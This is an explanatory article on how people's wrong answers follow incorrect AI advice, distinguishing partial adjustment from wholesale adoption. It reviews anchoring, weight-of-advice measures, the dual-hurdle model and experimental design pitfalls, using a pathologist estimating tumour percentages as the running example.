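# Partial adjustment and wholesale adoption in errors made with incorrect AI advice

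## How can a wrong AI answer become a person's wrong answer?

Doctors, pilots and other professionals use automated decision aids, programs that estimate a quantity, flag a danger or propose a diagnosis but leave the final decision to a person. The aids are usually right, but when one is wrong and a person gives a wrong answer by following it, researchers call the mistake a commission error. A wrong answer that repeats the aid's output suggests that the person adopted the aid's judgment in place of their own. One that lies between the aid's output and the answer the person would have given alone suggests that the person was still judging the case but was influenced by the aid.

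Suppose a pathologist looks at an image of a tissue sample and estimates the percentage of tumour cells. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used this task in an experiment on AI advice. Suppose also that the correct figure is 50, which she would report without help, but an AI system estimates 80. She might then report 62, or she might report 80.

Suppose a pathologist's unaided answer is 50 and the AI's incorrect output is 80. Her answer before she sees the output is her initial judgment, and her answer afterwards is her final judgment. A final judgment of 62 is a partial adjustment because it lies between her unaided answer and the AI's output. A final judgment of 80 is wholesale adoption because it matches the AI's output and her unaided answer was, or would have been, different. A pathologist who would have said 80 anyway has not adopted the AI's answer, since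 she and the AI made the same mistake separately. If she stays at 50, she has declined the advice and there is no error to explain.

The vocabulary of commission errors developed around aviation. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, used the term for cases in which people follow an automated directive without checking it against other information, or despite other information that contradicts it. An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the aid failed to flag it. Skitka's definition of a commission error assumes a cause, namely that the person did not check, or checked and overrode the evidence. That cause is in dispute, and a broader definition leaves it open by counting as a commission error any wrong answer or action that results from following incorrect advice from an automated aid.

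In Skitka's flight-simulation task, participants sometimes received a directive that contradicted their instruments, which they knew were always accurate. A response counted as a commission error if it was consistent with the directive. This rule is sensible for button presses, which are all-or-nothing, but it means that the task did not allow a partial adjustment like the pathologist's 62.

### Anchors and adjustment

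Anchoring is a familiar psychological explanation for answers like 62. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) used the term in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, where they proposed that people often estimate an unknown quantity by starting from an initial value, now called the anchor, and adjusting it. People typically adjust too little, so different anchors lead to different estimates, each biased towards its anchor.

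Their best-known demonstration used a wheel of fortune. Participants watched the wheel produce a number between 0 and 100, then considered a question such as what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. They said whether the true figure was higher or lower than the wheel's number, then reached their own estimate by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 in the group that received 10 and 45 in the group that received 65. A 55-point difference between two meaningless numbers had produced a 20-point difference between the median estimates, and paying people for accuracy did not shrink the effect. The typical participant's estimate was pulled toward the wheel's number but did not match it.

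People can also anchor on a number they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw the sequence written from 8 down to 1, and 512 among those who saw it written from 1 up to 8. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that the students multiplied the first few numbers, which gave a larger partial result for the descending sequence, and then adjusted upward from that result by too little.

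According to this explanation, the pathologist starts at 80, sees that it is too high for this slide, adjusts downward, and stops too soon. Such insufficient adjustment would produce an answer like 62.

This is only a prediction, however, and the evidence for insufficient adjustment is weaker than the textbook demonstrations suggest. The wheel experiment showed that an arbitrary number can shift estimates, but it could hardly show that people spontaneously start from such a number and adjust, because the instructions told them to do so. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, by Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, formalizes the idea and derives the prediction that people who have less time to adjust should end up closer to the anchor. Four studies with 898 participants failed to confirm this. In the two studies that replaced the usual numerical answer with a visual scale or a forced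 choice between two alternatives, the anchoring effect itself disappeared. Röseler and colleagues propose discarding the current version of the model, though they still consider adjustment models of some kind the most promising direction for anchoring research. An answer between two numbers is therefore compatible with insufficient adjustment but only weak evidence for it.

### Advice that carries information

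A larger difficulty in applying the wheel experiment to AI is that an AI system's estimate is usually related to the slide. The number on a spun wheel has nothing to do with the United Nations, so any influence it has on the answer is a mistake. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, compares using AI advice to making an offer on a four-bedroom house. It is sensible to start from the price of the three-bedroom house next door and adjust for the extra room. The neighbour's price is an anchor because the estimate starts there, and it is also good evidence.

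A little arithmetic shows how far a sensible person might move. Let the pathologist's estimates have a typical error of 10 points (a standard deviation, strictly) and let the AI's have the same, with the two sets of errors independent and leaning neither high nor low. The average of the two estimates then has a typical error of 10/√2, or about 7 points. Someone who always split the difference would do better over many slides than someone who ignored the AI. More generally, if *h* is the typical human error and *a* the typical AI error, the share of the distance towards the AI's estimate that makes the combined error smallest is

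*h*² / (*h*² + *a*²).

If the pathologist in the story and the AI have equal typical errors, this share is one half and she should report 65. If the AI's typical error is only 5 points, the share rises to 0.8 and she should report 74. Both are further from the truth than 62. The best available policy can still produce a commission error on a slide where the AI is badly wrong.

Collins objects to the phrase "anchoring bias" mainly because using a piece of information can make one decision worse without being a bias. In Collins's view, the AI's estimate is better understood as part of what the person reasonably believed beforehand. Rosbach and colleagues define anchoring as *disproportionate* influence, which requires a benchmark for proportionate influence. They too accept that giving half the weight to well-intentioned, independent advice is generally rational.

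Research on human advisers offers some evidence that advice is worth having. In *Pushing away from representative advice*, Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015) compared people who formed a judgment before receiving advice with people who received the advice first. They concluded that either order is better than no advice, as quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*.

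The argument is limited because its formula assumes the pathologist knows only two numbers and their track records, when she also has the slide in front of her. If the tissue plainly does not look like 80 percent tumour, the AI's general reliability is a poor guide to this case, and she should give its estimate much less weight. Whether her 62 is a fault therefore depends on what she could see on the slide.

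### Two routes to 62

"Partial adjustment" can mean two things, and conclusions that rely on the term depend on which is meant. The pathologist who answered 62 may have started from the AI's 80 and come down 18 points towards what the slide showed her, or she may have started from her own 50 and gone up 12 points towards the AI's answer.

The two routes involve different mistakes, though the second may not be a mistake at all. On the downward route, she starts from the AI's estimate and stops adjusting too early. On the upward route, she starts from her own correct estimate and moves 12 of the 30 points between it and the AI's. Researchers call that share, here 0.4, the weight of advice. It describes only where she ended up relative to the two estimates, so it would be 0.4 on either route.

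Only the downward route to 62 involves insufficient adjustment from the AI's output. If she instead moved up from her own first estimate, she may have made a deliberate compromise of the kind the arithmetic above supports. She may also have anchored on that estimate and moved too little towards the AI's, which deserves more weight on most slides. The same 62 could therefore reflect too much deference to the AI or too little.

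An answer of 80 is also ambiguous. She may never have formed a view of the slide, or she may have formed one and decided that the AI was more likely to be right. Collins similarly distinguishes two processes: adjusting from an anchor, and deferring to the AI unless there is a clear reason not to.

### What an experimenter gets to see

How much an experiment can show about the way a wrong AI answer became a participant's wrong answer depends on when the participant first sees the AI's output. In a two-stage design, the experimenter records a judgment, shows the advice, and records a second judgment. Research on advice between people has long used this design, which *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) describes as typical. Researchers studying human-AI decisions adopted it, calling it the judge-advisor system, and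 *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) is a recent study that uses it. Much the same design is also called "sequential" or "human-first".

In an AI-first design, the participant sees the AI's output before recording any judgment. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a workflow in which the recommendation comes first and the person decides whether to accept it. AI-first design also covers what *AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) calls the concurrent paradigm, where the problem and the advice appear together.

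For the pathologist, a two-stage experiment would yield all three numbers: 50, 80 and 62. An AI-first experiment would yield only 80 and 62, or 80 and 80. Losing the 50 is serious because, as Tejeda and colleagues point out, a person who agrees with the AI may have taken its advice or may have been going to give the same answer anyway. An experimenter can estimate the missing number only indirectly, for instance by asking other pathologists to judge the same slide without the AI. Their answers give a good idea of what pathologists in general would have said, but a weaker one of what this pathologist would have said.

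Two-stage experiments ask people for an initial judgment, which gives them a starting point of their own. A pathologist who has just written down 50 is unlikely to start from the AI's 80 and adjust downward. This design therefore measures most exactly how far people move from their first answer, but it is poorly suited to testing whether they start from the AI's number. In AI-first experiments, people could more plausibly start from that number, but there is no record of the unaided answer needed to check whether they did. The AI-first design is also closer to many workplaces, since showing the AI's recommendation at once simplifies the workflow and can save time, as Tejeda and colleagues note.

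### Why the difference matters in practice

Suppose two hospitals each have ten pathologists who would correctly report 50 on their own, but an AI system gives them all an estimate of 80. At the first hospital, all ten then report 62. At the second, six report 50 and four report 80. The average report is 62 and the average error is 12 points at both hospitals, so a study that published only averages would not show the difference.

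A patient might notice the difference between the two hospitals. If a treatment decision depends on whether the figure exceeds 70, the hospital with moderate errors gets all ten decisions right, and the other gets four wrong. If the threshold is 60 instead, the first hospital gets all ten wrong, and the second still gets four wrong. Neither pattern is safer in general. A few complete errors are worse when harm grows faster than the size of the error, but many moderate errors are worse when a small shift is enough to cross a threshold.

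Wholesale adoption is also easier to notice than partial adjustment. An auditor can count how often a pathologist's figure exactly matches the AI's, and look harder at someone who matches it every time. A partly adjusted figure, such as 62, looks like an ordinary independent estimate. A colleague who reads the same slide at 50 may well attribute the 12-point gap to normal disagreement, but would probably ask the pathologist about the 30-point gap that results from adopting the AI's figure.

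These errors also call for different remedies. Le and colleagues list several designs, known as cognitive forcing, that try to make people think before they accept a recommendation. The designs include showing the AI's answer only on request, requiring the person's own decision first, imposing a 30-second wait, and giving the AI's explanation without its recommendation. They make most sense for a pathologist who would otherwise copy the AI's 80 without studying the slide. Requiring a decision first could also help a pathologist who starts from 80 and adjusts too little, because she would no longer start from the AI's number. More thinking time is less obviously useful for one who has already studied the slide, arrived at 50 and then compromised. She lacks a way to tell that the AI is far off on this slide.

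## What pattern of answers would each account leave, and how is it measured?

Two-stage experiments usually reduce each pair of answers to one number, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) / (advice − initial judgment).

The pathologist who went from 50 to 62 after seeing the AI's 80 has a weight of (62 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 12/30, or 0.4. Staying at 50 would give a weight of 0, and reporting 80 would give 1. The weight would be negative if she moved away from the AI's answer (−0.2 if she reported 44) and above 1 if she overshot it (1.2 if she reported 86).

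Rearranging the formula gives

final judgment = *w* × advice + (1 − *w*) × initial judgment,

where *w* is the weight. Written this way, the final judgment looks like an average of the two earlier numbers, and it is tempting to conclude that the person averaged them. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, note that mean weights are commonly between 0.2 and 0.3, which researchers have taken to mean that people weigh their own opinions more heavily than advice. But the equation holds for any final judgment at all, including one that somebody copied, so it is no evidence that anyone averaged.

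### Equal averages, different errors

The two hospitals described earlier have the same mean error, 12 points, and the same mean weight of advice, 0.4. But everyone at the compromising hospital reports 62, while at the divided hospital 60% stay at 50 and 40% report 80.

The mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight, differs between the hospitals. It is 12² = 144 at the compromising hospital and 0.4 × 30² = 360 at the divided one. Only the divided hospital has errors of 30 points, and nobody there reports a figure near the average of 62.

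At the same average weight on advice, wholesale adoption produces a larger mean squared error than partial adjustment. If the initial judgments are correct, the advice is wrong by *d* points, and everyone moves a share *w* of the way toward it, the mean squared error is *w*²*d*². If a share *w* of people adopt the advice and the rest decline it, the mean squared error is *wd*², which is larger by a factor of 1/*w*. This factor is 2.5 at an average weight of 0.4 and 3.3 at 0.3. The average weight does not reveal this difference, which is proportionally largest when the weight is low, as it usually is in studies of advice. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a participant who ignores the advice on 70% of trials and copies it on the other 30%. The participant's mean weight is 0.3, a typical published figure,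 even though they never average their own judgment with the advice.

Nor do the possibilities end with these two hospitals. A third could have some people of each sort and still produce the same averages.

| Final judgments | Mean weight | Mean error | Mean squared error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All report 62 | 0.4 | 12 | 144 | 12 |
| 60% report 50, 40% report 80 | 0.4 | 12 | 360 | 30 |
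| 40% report 50, 40% report 65, 20% report 80 | 0.4 | 12 | 270 | 30 |

Without the raw data, a reader can sometimes tell from the published mean and standard deviation that a group was divided between ignoring the advice and adopting it. When all weights lie between 0 and 1 and their mean is *w*, their standard deviation cannot exceed √(*w*(1 − *w*)), and it reaches that limit only if every weight is 0 or 1. For a mean of 0.4 the limit is 0.49, so a standard deviation close to 0.49 would mean that most weights were near 0 or 1.

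The standard deviation can help distinguish partial adjustment from wholesale adoption only if it describes single answers. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* averaged each participant's weights across questions before summarising them, and reported a mean of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.22 in its first experiment. A participant with an average of 0.2 may have moved a fifth of the way towards the advice on every question, or copied it on one question in five and ignored it on the rest, and the two cannot be told apart from the averages.

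### Humps and spikes

The competing accounts make clearer predictions about the whole distribution of weights. If people start from the AI's 80 and adjust too little, the weights should peak somewhere between 0 and 1. The account does not specify where, since that should depend on how plainly the slide contradicts the AI. People who deliberately compromise upward from their own 50 would also produce a peak.

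Wholesale adoption leaves a spike at exactly 1. If everyone who does not adopt the AI's answer keeps their own, there is a second spike at 0 and nothing in between.

A spike at 1 is weaker evidence against adjustment than it may seem, because someone who starts from the AI's number and finds it plausible has no reason to move. If the pathologist would have said 76 on her own, she probably considers the AI's 80 possible and might keep it even after examining the slide carefully. Exact matches are stronger evidence against adjustment when the AI's number is far from anything she could have believed. A useful experiment would therefore vary the size of the AI's error. People who adjust should match the AI less often as its error becomes more obvious, whereas people who never look at the slide should match it equally often however large the error is.

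Love and colleagues keep this information by plotting, for each trial, how far the participant moved against how far the advice lay from the initial judgment. If a participant always adopts the advice, the points fall on a line with a slope of 1. Always declining it gives a flat line, and steadily compromising gives a line with a slope in between, such as 0.4. A participant who alternates between adopting and declining produces both the steep line and the flat one, with no points between them. The points can also follow a curve, which levels off if distant advice makes the person doubt the adviser and steepens if it makes them doubt themselves. A histogram of the weight of advice cannot show such a curve, because the weight is the movement divided by the distance, and the histogram does not record the distance itself.

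A yes-or-no verdict cannot show any of these patterns, because a small shift that crosses the threshold between yes and no looks the same as a complete change of mind.

### Divided groups and divided people

If pathologists at the divided hospital judge many slides and the weights still pile up at 0 and 1, there are two possible explanations. Four of the ten may copy the AI every time while the other six never do, or all ten may copy it on 40% of slides, perhaps the hardest to read. Both patterns would produce the same pooled histogram. Love and colleagues point out that a histogram of everybody's trials cannot show whether different people use different strategies or people change strategy between trials. The difference matters because the hospital could retrain four copiers, but would gain little by singling out individuals if everyone copied on hard slides.

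Counting how often each person adopts the AI's answer helps show whether some people are more likely to adopt it than others. Suppose ten pathologists each see ten slides on which the AI is badly wrong. If everyone had the same 40% chance of adopting its answer on every slide, the counts would average 4 with a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 1.5. It would be unremarkable for one person to adopt two answers and another six. If four people always copied the AI and six never did, every count would be 10 or 0, and the standard deviation would be about 4.9. A spread well above 1.5 therefore indicates that people differ in how likely they are to adopt the AI's answer.

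Obtaining enough trials is difficult because participants soon lose trust in an AI that is wrong on many slides, and an experiment on commission errors is meant to examine that trust. In Love and colleagues' experiment, participants put less weight on recommendations once these became less accurate. The experiment used a quick perceptual task, estimating the proportions of blue and orange in a display, which let the researchers ask each participant for 105 pairs of judgments.

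With fewer trials per person, a statistical model can estimate each person's tendencies more reliably by also using the group's results. *Strategies for integrating disparate social information* (Molleman, Tump and colleagues, 2020) took this approach with 95 participants. In each of 30 rounds, participants estimated the number of animals in an image, saw three other people's estimates and answered again. Some compromised almost every time and others never changed their estimates, so a single average for the whole group would have described neither pattern.

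### The dual-hurdle model

If declining, adopting and compromising are different responses, an analysis can estimate them separately. Himmelstein's dual-hurdle model (2022), which Himmelstein and Budescu summarise, does this. A hurdle model is a statistical model for measurements that cluster at a particular value. One part gives the probability of that value, and another describes the remaining measurements.

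*Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* uses a single-hurdle model. People keep their initial estimate with some probability, and otherwise the weight they give the advice is drawn from a bell-shaped curve. The mean weight is then the probability of moving multiplied by the average weight among those who move. This model separates people who decline advice from people who use it, but it is unhelpful for studying commission errors because it puts copiers and compromisers under the same curve. The dual-hurdle model adds a separate probability for a weight of exactly 1, which means copying the advice.

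The model has two stages. In the first, the person declines, adopts or compromises, with these probabilities:

P(decline) = exp(*β*₁*x*) / (1 + exp(*β*₁*x*) + exp(*β*₂*x*))

P(adopt) = exp(*β*₂*x*) / (1 + exp(*β*₁*x*) + exp(*β*₂*x*))

P(compromise) = 1 − P(decline) − P(adopt).

Here *x* stands for the circumstances of one answer, such as how far the advice was from the initial judgment or whether it came from an algorithm. The model is a multinomial logistic regression, in which exp(*β*₁*x*) is the odds of declining rather than compromising, and exp(*β*₂*x*) is the odds of adopting rather than compromising. The coefficients in *β*₁ and *β*₂ measure how much each circumstance favours declining and adopting, respectively, over compromising.

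At the hospital in the last row of the table, for example, pathologists decline as often as they compromise, so exp(*β*₁*x*) is 1. They adopt half as often as they compromise, so exp(*β*₂*x*) is 0.5. The denominator is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the probabilities are 0.4 for declining, 0.2 for adopting and 0.4 for compromising.

The second stage applies only to people who compromise. Their weight comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves covering the range between 0 and 1:

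weight ~ Beta(*φμ*, *φ*(1 − *μ*)), with *μ* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*₃*x*)) and *φ* = exp(*β*₄*x*).

The parameter *μ* is the average size of a compromise. At the example hospital it is 0.5, since compromisers go halfway from 50 to 80. The parameter *φ*, called the precision, controls how tightly compromises cluster around that average, and their variance is *μ*(1 − *μ*) / (1 + *φ*). With *μ* at 0.5 and *φ* at 20, the standard deviation is about 0.11, or roughly 3 points of tumour percentage, and most compromisers report something between 62 and 68. With *φ* at 2 instead, every weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Below 2 the curve is U-shaped, with most of the supposed compromises close to 0 or 1, which suggests that many of them are imprecise refusals and copies. The coefficients in *β*₃ and *β*₄ let the average size and the spread of compromises vary with circumstances.

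Putting the stages together, the mean weight is

P(adopt) + P(compromise) × *μ*,

which at the example hospital is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. Suppose that time pressure raises it to 0.5. One possibility is that 30% now adopt the AI's answer and only 30% decline it. Another is that people sort themselves as before but compromisers go three-quarters of the way instead of half. Or adoption stays at 20% while half of those who used to decline start to compromise. All three changes produce exactly 0.5. With the AI wrong by 30 points, however, the first adds complete errors of 30, the second enlarges existing errors from 15 points to 22.5, and the third creates new errors of 15 among people who had been right. An ordinary comparison of means would report the same effect of time pressure in each case.

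The model can separate these changes because it treats weights of 0, weights of 1 and weights in between as different kinds of data. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied it to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies.

Himmelstein and Budescu describe the first stage as a low-effort discrete decision and the second as high-effort averaging, but this psychological reading needs more caution because the weights do not measure effort. A pathologist may report 80 after studying the slide for five minutes, while a colleague may split the difference in two seconds. A weight of 0 also does not prove that someone chose to decline the advice. A person who always averages but gives the AI very little weight will often return to the initial figure after rounding to a whole number. Evidence about how people reached their answers has to come from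 other data, such as response times or a record of what they looked at.

### When there is no initial judgment

Researchers cannot calculate the weight of advice in an AI-first experiment. They can still examine error proximity, which is how close wrong answers given with the AI are to its wrong output, compared with wrong answers given without it.

Errors made with the AI's advice have to be compared with errors made without it. Suppose the correct figure is 50, the AI's estimate is 80, and pathologists who get the slide wrong report 68 on average if they saw the estimate and 66 if they didn't. The AI has added very little to the error, but without the second average it would seem to have moved them most of the way from 50 to 80.

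People and AI systems can make similar errors without influencing each other, because the same cases can mislead both. Tumour percentage depends on the number of tumour cells, not the area they cover, and Rosbach and colleagues note that epithelial cells, which give rise to many tumours, are much larger than inflammatory cells. A pathologist who judges partly by area will therefore overestimate the percentage on some slides, and an AI system that fails to detect small inflammatory cells will overestimate it on the same slides.

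The baseline of unaided answers needs to come from the same slides as the aided answers, because the slides on which an AI fails are not a random selection. Rosbach and colleagues' experiment has such a baseline. Its 28 pathology experts made estimates for the same 20 images without the AI and, two weeks later, with it.

Exact matches also need a baseline. If 10% of pathologists report 80 unaided and 40% report 80 after seeing the AI give that answer, the AI probably accounts for the extra 30 percentage points. That is a third of the 90% who would otherwise have given a different answer. This assumes that those who would have said 80 anyway still say it, which seems safe enough when the AI's answer matches theirs.

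A less obvious weakness of error proximity is that the AI can change who is wrong. Suppose that eight of ten pathologists would correctly report 50 without help and two would report 70. The only wrong answers are the two 70s, 10 points from the AI's 80. If all ten see the AI's estimate and move 40% of the way towards it, the eight report 62 and the two report 74. All ten are then wrong, and their answers are on average 15.6 points from the AI's. Every pathologist moved towards the AI, yet the average wrong answer is farther from it than before. An analysis restricted to wrong answers would therefore show no pull towards the AI. Also reporting the number of errors and the average distance for all answers avoids this problem. In this example, the average distance for all answers falls from 26 points to 15.6.

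An experimenter can also remove shared difficulty by showing different wrong outputs for the same slide. If pathologists are randomly assigned to see either 80 or 20, the slide itself can't explain a difference between the groups' answers. Love and colleagues' recommendations had a similar advantage, because the computer drew them at random around the true value, so they were unrelated to whatever made a display hard to judge. However, errors generated this way are less realistic. Rosbach and colleagues deliberately used a working AI system so that participants would see the kinds of mistakes such systems make.

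### Clipping and division by zero

Routine data handling can create or hide the patterns that matter, even when the initial judgment, advice and final judgment are all recorded. The most common step is clipping the weights, which replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. This is harmless when few answers fall outside that range. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* clipped 2.67% of its weights. *Opinion Formation by Social Influence* includes out-of-range answers, which made up 3.9% of answers, in the histogram columns at 0 and 1.

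In Love and colleagues' experiment the figure was 26%. Clipping created peaks at 0 and 1 in the histogram, which made it seem that many people had declined or adopted the recommendation. Participants had answered by moving a slider with a mouse, and Love and colleagues suggest that people who meant to repeat their own answer or the recommendation often missed slightly. Such a miss changes the weight less when the two answers are far apart. Consistent with this, weights above 1 made up about 14% of answers when recommendations were close to the truth but 7% when they were often far from it.

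Clipping also treats slips unevenly. A pathologist who means to copy 80 but enters 81 has a weight of 1.03, which is clipped to 1 and counts as adoption. If she enters 79, her weight is 0.97 and counts as a compromise. At the other end of the scale, clipping can make random variation look like influence from the advice. Suppose the advice is 3 points above someone's initial judgment, they ignore it, and their second answer is equally likely to be 2 points higher or 2 points lower than their first. The raw weights are 0.67 and −0.67, which average to 0. The clipped weights are 0.67 and 0, which average to 0.33, close to the typical published weight of advice.

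Some studies, including *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* and *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, use absolute distances in the formula. This avoids negative values but loses the direction of the change. A pathologist who moved from 50 down to 38 after seeing the AI's 80 would have a weight of 0.4, the same as the one who moved up to 62. The normalised score that Rosbach and colleagues use also loses the direction.

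When the advice equals the initial judgment, the formula divides by zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions* explains that sticking to one's own answer and following the advice are then the same act. That study excluded 2.33% of its answers for this reason, and *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* also excluded clinicians' survival estimates that already matched the advice. Excluding such answers is right when the aim is to measure movement, but it also discards cases in which a pathologist and the AI both say 80 and the AI's agreement stops her from looking again.

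A weight of 0 is also hard to interpret when the advice is close to the initial estimate. Across six experiments in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) found that people were much more likely to keep their initial estimate when the advice was near it. They suggest that people treat a small difference as no difference. Near advice also raised confidence the most, so it had an effect even when its weight was 0. Among people who started at 50, a spike at 0 may therefore include some who rejected an AI estimate of 80 and others who saw an AI estimate of 52, felt reassured and kept their answer. Separating the weights by the distance between advice and initial estimate, or plotting movement against that distance, distinguishes the two groups.

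### Rounding and near-copies

The dual-hurdle model counts a weight as adoption only if it is exactly 1, so the number of adoptions depends partly on how people round. Suppose the pathologist's first estimate is 50 and the AI's is 78.4. If she copies the AI's estimate but rounds it to 78, her weight is 28/28.4, or 0.99, and the model counts her answer as a compromise. If she rounds it to 80, her weight is 1.06, which is clipped to 1 and counted as adoption.

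Rounded advice causes the opposite error. Many people report percentages in fives and tens, so if the AI also gives a round number such as 80, some answers will match it by coincidence. An experimenter can guard against both errors by showing an unrounded value and asking for answers to the same precision. Hardly anyone would arrive at 78.4 independently, so an exact match is strong evidence of copying. However, the decimal may make the AI seem more precise than it is. Typed answers work better than a slider here because they avoid the accidental hand movements that affected Love and colleagues' data.

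Answers that nearly copy the AI's are hard to classify even with careful recording. A pathologist who sees the AI's answer of 80 and reports 78 has a weight of 0.93. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* defines any revised answer strictly between the two opinions as a compromise, so hers counts as one. She may have adjusted from 80 and stopped very soon, or taken the AI's answer and changed it slightly so that it felt like her own. Both processes produce the same report, so we can't tell them apart from the numbers, and the difference hardly matters for the patient.

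When Molleman and colleagues added a separate tendency to adopt another person's estimate to their model, its fit did not reliably improve, although some participants had adopted such estimates. They note that compromising can look like adoption. If the curve for partial adjustment extends close to 1, the value for full adoption, it can also fit the cases of copying, so adding a separate tendency to copy may not improve the model's fit.

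One check is to count an answer as adoption if it falls within a set distance of the AI's, and then vary that distance. If 20% of answers fall within half a point and 22% within two points, there is a spike at the AI's value, whereas a steady rise from 3% to 12% indicates a broad hump that overlaps it. The distance should be measured in points on the answer scale, not as a weight. A tolerance of 0.05 in weight allows a miss of 1.5 points when the advice is 30 points from the person's initial answer, but only 0.2 points when it is 4 points away.

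### Regression weights

Regression avoids the awkward ratio. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, make the case for it, and Rebholz (2023) gives the basic model. For person *i* and case *j*,

final*ᵢⱼ* = *wᵢⱼ* × advice*ᵢⱼ* + (1 − *wᵢⱼ*) × initial*ᵢⱼ* + error*ᵢⱼ*.

The weight *wᵢⱼ* is the sum of an overall weight, a deviation for the person and a deviation for the case. Estimating it doesn't require dividing by the difference between advice and initial judgment, so cases where the two coincide cause no problem. Slips of the mouse go into the error term instead of producing extreme weights. The personal deviations show whether some people rely on the advice more than others.

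But a regression weight is still an average. If four pathologists always copy the AI and six never do, the personal deviations from the average weight show the split. If each pathologist instead copies on 40% of slides, and those slides vary from person to person, everyone's weight comes out near 0.4, as if they had all moved partway toward the AI's estimate. The residuals, which are the gaps between the actual answers and those the regression predicts, show that they didn't. When the initial judgment is 50 and the AI's estimate is 80, the regression predicts 62, but the actual answers are either 50 or 80, which leaves residuals of −12 or +18.

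Love and colleagues fitted three models to each participant's data: a straight line, a curve for people who doubt the adviser when the advice is far from their own answer, and a curve for people who doubt themselves when it is. None of the three was a mixture of adopting and declining the advice. A straight line could therefore rank first among these models even for a participant who alternated between the two, because the average of that behaviour is also a straight line. The case against alternation rests instead on the plots of individual trials, where Love and colleagues saw little sign of it.

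Rosbach and colleagues also point out that when judge and adviser draw on the same information, their estimates rise and fall together, so a regression cannot reliably estimate how much each contributed to the final answer. This problem applies to a pathologist and an AI that look at the same slide.

### Judging twice without advice

People change their answers when asked again, even if they have received no advice. A pathologist who reported 50 two weeks ago might report 58 today because she noticed something new or because her estimates vary. If the screen also showed the AI's estimate of 80, the 8-point change would be scored as a weight of 0.27 on the AI's advice, as if she had compromised with it.

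A control group that judges twice without advice shows how much answers change when there is no AI to influence them. The analyst can calculate the weight each control participant would appear to have given the AI's estimate, had they seen it, and compare the distribution of these weights with the advised group's. If 15% of the control group's answers would count as partial adjustments towards the AI's estimate of 80, then some of the partial adjustments in the advised group were presumably not caused by the advice. The same comparison gives a baseline for exact matches and for movement away from the AI's estimate.

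As a control, Love and colleagues withheld the recommendation on 20% of trials and just asked for a second answer. They report that these trials also discouraged hasty first answers. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that made both estimates unaided, so some of the movement between their two sessions may be ordinary random variation. Such variation would tend to blur spikes in the distribution of answers into a hump, making wholesale adoption look like partial adjustment.

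Such a control still cannot show what people would have done without first stating their own judgment. Himmelstein and Budescu report in *The Effect of Explicit Prior Judgment Elicitation on Belief Change* that past research has found clear differences in final beliefs between people who had to state a prior judgment and those who did not. Measuring that effect requires another group with an AI-first design, in which people see the AI's advice before stating any judgment.

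## Do people average numerical advice with their own estimate, or choose one of the two?

Most experiments on numerical advice have used estimates from other people, and their results are usually summarised as judges moving 20% to 30% of the way towards the advice. Soll and Larrick (2009) looked at individual responses, in tasks such as estimating the mean salary of graduates from various business schools, and found that people mainly either chose one of the two estimates or averaged them. Love and colleagues describe the resulting histogram of weights as having peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1, where earlier work had reported a single mean.

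In four of Soll and Larrick's experiments, people chose one of the two estimates outright in close to 50% of cases, took the simple average in about 20%, and compromised with unequal weights in the remaining 30% or so, according to Bednarik and Schultze (2015) in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*.

"Choosing" here means either keeping one's own estimate or adopting the advice, and only adoption carries the full error of wrong advice into the final answer. A rough calculation suggests that people adopted the advice less often than they kept their own estimate. Suppose the mean weight of advice was 0.3, a typical figure, and unequal compromises went 40% of the way to the advice on average, which is a guess. Splitting the difference then contributes 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the mean, and unequal compromises contribute 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The remaining 0.08 comes from adoption,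 so people would have adopted the advice in about 8% of cases and kept their own estimate in about 42%. Even if unequal compromises had contributed nothing, a mean of 0.3 would limit adoption to 20% of cases.

The meta-analysis by Helmer and colleagues, which applied the dual-hurdle model to 49 studies, also found that compromise was the most common response overall and that full adoption was relatively rare. This is compatible with Soll and Larrick's conclusion that people favour choosing, because Soll and Larrick group declining and adopting together as choosing, while the meta-analysis counts them separately. In the rough figures above, people choose half the time (42% decline and 8% adopt), but compromise, at 50%, is still the most common of the three responses.

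Helmer and colleagues also found large differences between studies and between participants. In some studies, people declined advice more often than they compromised between it and their own estimate. An overall adoption rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a particular group, such as pathologists using an AI system, will adopt the advice they receive.

### When copying is the better policy

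Soll and Larrick's PAR model compares the accuracy of choosing and averaging, based on the probability that the judge can tell whose estimate is better, the difference in accuracy between judge and adviser, and the redundancy of their information. Averaging was more accurate across a wide range of realistic conditions. Most participants in Soll and Larrick's studies would have been more accurate if they had always averaged.

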